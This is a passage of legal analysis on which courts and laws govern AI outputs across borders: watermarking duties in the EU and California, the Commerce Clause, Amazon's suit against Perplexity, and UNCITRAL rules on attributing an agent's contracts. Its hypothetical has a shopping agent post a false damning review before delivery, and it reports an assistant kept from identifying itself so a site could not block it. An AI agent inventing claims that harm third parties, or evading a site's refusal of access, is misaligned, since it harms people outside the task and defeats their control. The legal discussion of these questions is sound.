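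Both tests measured what viewers were told, not whether the mark survived. A platform could keep a mark in the file and display nothing. Viewers would see no label either way, but a lawyer who downloaded the clip could still use a surviving mark to find out which tool made it. Both tests also predate the European and Californian duties, so they show how platforms behave voluntarily.

Even a platform that tries to read a mark may find that it is gone. Becker, whose bill tightened the technical requirements, acknowledged that some kinds of mark cannot yet withstand ordinary processing such as file compression. California requires a mark to be "extraordinarily difficult to remove" only to the extent technically feasible, so a provider whose marks disappear may still have complied.

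Different formats are a further obstacle. The Seedance clips that circulated on X in early 2026 came from a service in China, where ByteDance had to label them. From January, Californian law will probably require X to show hidden marks, but only those compatible with widely adopted specifications from an established standards body. It's debatable whether a Chinese national standard that few Western companies use would qualify. If it doesn't, X could lawfully ignore a mark that ByteDance was legally obliged to add. The EU and California are less likely to have this problem with each other, since in the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the experts who led the European work on marking described the two sets of rules as aligned.

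### Pigs in Iowa and pictures in Texas

California's Act requires a mark on "any" image, video or audio that a covered system makes, not only those made for Californians. Read literally, it applies to a picture that a Texas company makes for a Texas customer, if people in California can use the same tool. An American company might object that one state is regulating the whole country.

The objection rests on the US Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between the states. Courts infer from it that states may not obstruct that trade even when Congress has passed no law, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause. This mainly stops states from favouring their own businesses, but courts can also strike down an even-handed law if its burden on interstate trade clearly outweighs its local benefits. Some judges had also read older cases to mean that a state law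 was almost automatically invalid if its practical effect was to control business outside the state. In 1997 a federal judge in New York relied partly on this idea to block a state law on indecent material online, because a website can't easily keep out one state's readers.

The Supreme Court rejected that further rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Californians eat a lot of pork and produce almost none, so the cost fell on farmers in states such as Iowa. All nine justices refused to treat a law as invalid merely because it changes how people work in other states. They disagreed about whether the burden was too great, and the producers lost five to four.

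*Ross* helps California defend its labelling law, which treats local and outside companies alike. Many of the largest AI companies are Californian, so it would be hard to call the Act protectionist. But the pork law in *Ross* applied only to meat sold in California, so an Iowa farmer could keep the old pens for pigs sold in Ohio. The Court also distinguished that law from laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state. Applying the Act to a picture that one Texan makes for another looks like that kind of regulation, unless the possibility that the picture will reach a Californian's phone counts as a connection.

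A judge could avoid the problem by reading the Act to cover only content made for users in California or distributed there. This would save the law but weaken it, because providers would have to guess where each file was going, which marking at the source was meant to avoid. Most companies would probably still mark everything, since running two versions of a system is more trouble than adding a mark.

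### Washington against the states

The federal government has been trying to displace state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. In the same order he told officials to list state laws they considered burdensome, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that have them, and called for a federal statute to override them.

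An executive order can't repeal a state's statute, and after *Ross* the commerce argument is not strong against a law that treats everyone alike. The order also singled out laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, and that objection may be the greater threat to a labelling rule. Governor Newsom still signed both of the 2026 amendments more than nine months after the order. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) described "growing tension" at the time in how the United States governs AI.

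If Washington overrode the Californian Act, American providers that sell in Europe would still have to mark their output there. Losing the Act's platform duty, which starts in January, would matter more, because the European rules do not require platforms to read or keep the marks.

### Whose marking law applies

Marking content at the source makes jurisdiction easier to decide, because it depends on where the provider offers its system, not on where a clip ended up or whether its maker could have foreseen that. The provider chooses where to offer its system and can usually prove it. Several countries can also regulate the same file without much conflict, because a company can add both a Chinese label and a European mark to one video, whereas it can't remove a post worldwide and also leave it up in America.

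The doctor could benefit from California's law. If the video company's tool is open to people in California, the Act, read literally, requires a hidden mark on the Brazilian user's clip, even though the company blocks Dutch users. Whether anyone in Utrecht learns of the mark depends on the platform. A large network that builds a system to show marks to Californians may well switch it on everywhere, but Californian law doesn't give Dutch viewers a right to that. Only public authorities in California can sue over a breach. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a single breach that lasts a year would carry a penalty of about $1.8 million.

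The same difficulties arise when a provider does not cooperate. A service offered only in countries without a marking law does not have to mark its clips, and they can still reach the Netherlands. California can't easily punish a foreign website, just as Ofcom can't easily collect fines from 4chan. Also, the more reliably honest companies mark their videos, the more convincing an unmarked fake becomes. Becker raised this problem about visible labels, but it applies equally to hidden ones. Someone who wants to frame a doctor therefore has good reason to choose a tool that leaves no mark.

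## Software agents that act abroad for their users

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as buying, posting or signing up, with little supervision. A person sets a goal and the agent works out the steps, which may take it to websites in countries the person never thought about. A hidden mark can show that an AI system made a video, but it is little help when the system has bought something or accepted a contract.

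### A bearing from Łódź

Suppose someone in Hamilton, Ontario, tells an agent to find the cheapest bearing for an old washing machine, order it and review the seller. An American company provides the agent and runs it on its own servers in Virginia. The agent finds a shop in the Polish city of Łódź, opens an account, ticks a box to accept the shop's terms, and pays. One of the terms is a forum clause, which names the courts that will hear disputes, in this case those of Łódź. The agent then finishes the task at once by posting a review in Polish on the shop's website, complaining that the bearing arrived cracked, although the shop has not yet shipped it.

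The shop's owner loses customers and wants to sue, but it is hard to name anyone who targeted Poland. The user wanted a low price and didn't care where the shop was. The provider offered a shopping agent to Canadians and had no plans for Polish shops. The agent chose the shop, but nobody can sue software. At a hearing over another shopping agent, the American judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters report published on Stockopedia. If not, a court looking for someone's decision to deal with Poland may not find one, even though the order and the review both went there.

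A judge could avoid this problem by asking who was likely to read the review, as the Hamburg court did with Grok's post about Campact. Nearly everyone who reads a Polish review on a Polish shop's page is in Poland, so the review is connected to Poland even if nobody chose that country. The judge would still have to decide whose review it was.

Foreseeability gives more definite answers:

| Event | Could the user foresee it? | Could the provider foresee it? |
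|---|---|---|
| The agent deals with a foreign shop | Yes, having set no limit on the country | Yes, as a near certainty across thousands of orders |
| The agent deals with this shop | Only if it asked for approval first | Not in advance, though its system had the shop's address |
| The agent posts a false review | Hardly, unless the user knew it would post before delivery | Yes, as a general risk, because language models sometimes invent facts |

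The agent's provider is in a weaker position than the company that made the doctor's video, which could not tell where a clip went after a user downloaded it. The provider is still running the agent when it deals with the Polish shop, and the agent can read the shop's address, currency and language. The provider could therefore limit the agent to certain countries, a geo-block on destinations instead of users. A judge might treat the shop's location as the *Briskin* majority treated the location of a phone, if data passing through a company's computers counts as something the company knows.

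### Whose visit to Amazon?

The best-documented dispute over an agent is between two American companies, Amazon and Perplexity. Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity then declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

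Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) reported Amazon's argument that Perplexity was trespassing even though the trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity called the legal threat bullying.

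On 9 March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to temporarily keep its assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts. The judge considered Amazon's refusal decisive, whether or not the customers had given the assistant permission (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and set it aside on 4 August.

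The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next, according to the opinion excerpted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). The judges held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, through the user's own computer. They wrote that the assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary people who shop with agents.

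The Ninth Circuit did not rule on jurisdiction. Perplexity is a San Francisco company (Eslinger (2025), in *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over Shopper-Impersonating AI Tool*), and Amazon sued it in a federal court there. But whether the user or the provider acted also matters in cross-border cases, because American courts count only a defendant's own contacts with a place. If the visit to the Polish shop counts as the act of the user in Ontario, the provider can argue that it stayed in Virginia while a customer took its product abroad, as the Robinsons took their Audi to Oklahoma.

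The ruling gives the provider limited support for that argument. The judges confined it to the word "access" in one statute and to the evidence before them. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does, and a claim over a false review is a tort claim. Comet also worked through the user's browser, whereas the servers in Virginia connect to the Polish shop directly. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user could be seen as giving Perplexity the key, with Perplexity then entering Amazon's computers. That description fits an agent on the provider's servers better than Comet.

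Goldman, the law professor who runs the blog where McCarthy wrote, compares the case with two older American rulings that had different outcomes. In one, a cable company kept a recorder on its own premises for its subscribers, and the court held that the subscribers made the copies because they pressed the button. In the other, Ticketmaster won against a company that had supplied ticket brokers with software for buying scarce tickets. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users. Past some "undefined and currently invisible line", the provider would count as the one who acted.

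### Amazon turns to its terms of service

The Ninth Circuit left its decision in place in September (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeal judges. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to stop it from shopping on Amazon. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, notes that both the complaint and the block rely on contract law instead of anti-hacking law.

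People who sent Muse to Amazon saw a popup warning that access by an unauthorised agent breaks conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon also says that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use login details without seeing them.

The Ninth Circuit had noted in a footnote that Amazon can still control access through its terms for users. Terms of service bind the people who accept them, so the customer may be liable for breaking them even though Perplexity or Meta designed the agent. Goldman sees risks either way. If contracts can block agents, people may incur liability by accident unless they check the terms of every site they visit. If contracts can't, a shop that has clearly refused agents gets no help from the law.

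### The UNCITRAL rules

Contract law has more detailed rules than hacking law on whose act an agent's purchase is. In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own legislation. It has no force in a country that has not done so. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to a person:

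1. If the parties to a contract have agreed on a procedure for attributing actions, they follow it.
2. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
3. An unexpected outcome is not enough on its own to prevent attribution.

According to the guide, the person in question is whoever has the strongest link to the action, judged objectively. Courts can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for and what is usual in the trade. The provider controls much of how the shopping agent works, but the user started it and gets the bearing. The order is therefore almost certainly the user's, even if the user never knew the shop existed.

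Article 8 of the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting is an optional provision that countries can adopt to protect the person who used the system. The other party can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If an agent orders 400 bearings for a private address, the user has a good case, since any shop owner should suspect a mistake.

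The protection is weaker if the agent hides that it is software, because a shop owner who thinks a person placed the order has less reason to suspect that the buyer did not expect it. Perplexity's refusal to identify its assistant helped the assistant get into Amazon's store, but the same refusal might weaken the protection of a user in a country that had adopted Article 8.

The Model Law has no rule on which court hears a dispute, but an older UNCITRAL text, the 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, helps to locate the order. That law, which over 90 states have enacted, treats a message as coming from the sender's place of business, or from the sender's home if there is no place of business, wherever the computers are. The order for the bearing therefore came from Ontario, even though the servers were in Virginia.

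The false review is outside the Model Law, which covers only the making and performance of contracts. UNCITRAL suggests that the law's principles may still guide countries on other claims, but the answer would be less certain here because the user asked for a review but not a false one, and the provider had far more control than the user over how the agent writes. UNCITRAL also distinguishes attribution from liability, so a court could attribute the review to the user and still have to decide whether the user was at fault.

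### Terms that choose the court

American courts usually enforce forum clauses, even in small print. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the US Supreme Court enforced a clause on a Washington State couple's cruise ticket that required disputes to be heard in Florida. But the company has to bring its terms to the customer's attention. In 2026 xAI tried to use a clause in its terms to move a Grok user's privacy case from California to Texas. The judge refused because neither the sign-up screen nor the chat screen gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. xAI could avoid this with new users by redesigning the screens.

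The company has also sued under its terms of service. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York, alleging that Grok had produced sexualised images of her. xAI sued her in Texas. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On* reports that xAI told the Texas court she had broken its terms by suing in New York.

St. Clair was both a customer and the alleged victim of pictures that other people had requested. Whether a clause she accepted as a customer covers a complaint about those pictures depends on the clause's wording and on how fair a court finds it. The issue will recur because many people who appear in unwanted AI images will have an account with the company or its social network.

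Most victims of an output have no such contract. The Dutch doctor could not sign up for the tool that made the false video, and Campact did not need to be a customer to bring its complaint about Grok. A forum clause between a provider and its user ordinarily has no effect on these victims. If the review from Ontario had also called the shop's packer a thief, the packer could ignore both the shop's clause and the provider's and use the ordinary rules on where to sue.

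### Can an agent accept a clause for its user?

Amazon's customers accepted its terms themselves when they opened their accounts, but in Łódź only the agent saw the terms. The American rule on notice depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed on the screen, and no person was looking at it. Sookman raised a related doubt about whether OpenAI's crawlers could accept the terms of Canadian news sites.

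If users were free of the clause because no person reviewed it, anyone could avoid a shop's terms by sending an agent, and shops would have good reason to shut agents out. It seems fairer to hold users to ordinary terms that their agents accept, since they chose to shop this way and the agent can read every line. UNCITRAL's Article 5 supports this result by preventing courts from denying effect to an acceptance solely because no person reviewed it. Users can still raise other objections, such as that the clause is unfair.

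European law on the form of such clauses would not be an obstacle either. In a 2015 case about a car dealer who had clicked to accept a website's terms, the EU's Court of Justice found the click sufficient because the dealer could have saved and printed the text first. The Court did not require proof that the dealer had read it, and an agent can save a text more reliably than most people do.

A clause naming the courts of Łódź is unsurprising in a Polish shop's terms, so Article 8 would not help the user against it. It would be more useful against a clause requiring the buyer of one cheap bearing to arbitrate in Singapore, provided the shop's owner knew or should have known that an agent was placing the order.

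The agent's acceptance of the clause may not help the owner much, because the clause covers disputes about the order and probably does not cover a complaint that the review damaged the shop's reputation. The Court of Justice has read general clauses narrowly. In another 2015 case it held that they did not cover buyers' claims against a secret cartel, since the buyers could not have foreseen such a dispute when they signed.

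### Proposals for keeping track of agents

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists places whose law might govern an AI system. If the American provider's agent had passed the job of writing the review to a second company's agent in Ireland, those places would be Canada, the United States, Ireland and Poland. The list doesn't rank them, and a provider can change one of them by moving its servers.

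Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, focus on tracing responsibility. They argue that organisations manage their software's accounts and credentials much less carefully than their staff's, and that conflicting rules in the EU, the United States and China make this worse. One arrangement they describe records every handover between agents in a form others can verify cryptographically. With such a record, the shop's owner could prove which company's system wrote the review.

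But the framework addresses the organisations that run agents, so the American provider would hold the record. To obtain it, the owner would still need an order from a court with power over the provider. Even a perfect record would not show whether anyone had aimed the review at Poland.

The parties can also settle matters by contract in advance. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted model terms for dealings between businesses. They drafted them with UNCITRAL for the European Law Institute, which had not approved them as of May 2026. The terms might suit a repair company that regularly orders from the same Polish wholesaler, and the two companies could agree on a court at the same time. They don't fit the user in Hamilton, who is a consumer and whose agent found the shop only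 minutes before ordering. If the user and the shop had both joined an online marketplace, its rules could serve instead, since UNCITRAL's first rule on attribution accepts a procedure laid down by a platform.

While drafting the Model Law, UNCITRAL also discussed the idea that a company's state of mind might show in how it designed a system and in the circumstances in which somebody used it. This idea could help courts with targeting, but UNCITRAL left it out and trusted judges to find the relevant factors in each case. A judge in the shop's case could ask whether the provider let its agent order from any country and post reviews before delivery. If so, the provider had accepted that the agent would deal with Polish shops, much as a trader in *Pammer* could be "minded" to serve foreign customers without having a particular one in mind. The result would be quite different for a provider that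 had limited its agent to Canadian shops.

### Whom the shop's owner would sue

The user is easier to sue. An Ontario court can hear a claim against someone who lives there. If the owner sued in Poland instead, where readers saw the review, an Ontario court might well enforce the judgment under the Canadian rule that worried the judges in *Bangoura*. But the user would have a better defence on fault, because they neither wrote the review nor could read it.

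The provider had more control over the review but would be harder to sue in Poland. It has no Polish customers, and an American court would check the Polish court's jurisdiction under the SPEECH Act before enforcing a libel judgment. The owner could reply that the provider's own servers posted the review on a Polish website. In the OpenAI case, Justice Kimmel counted crawling Canadian sites as part of doing business in Ontario, and an agent that buys things and posts reviews does more in a country than a crawler. Buying one bearing would be weak evidence of doing business in Poland, but several thousand Polish orders a month would be much stronger, even if every customer was Canadian.

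If the user lost, they might try to recover the money from the provider. UNCITRAL leaves such claims to other law, and the provider's terms would probably send them to an American court. The user might still be able to sue at home. In *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), a privacy case, the Supreme Court of Canada let a woman in British Columbia sue there despite a clause that sent disputes to California courts, partly because she had no real power to bargain over Facebook's terms.
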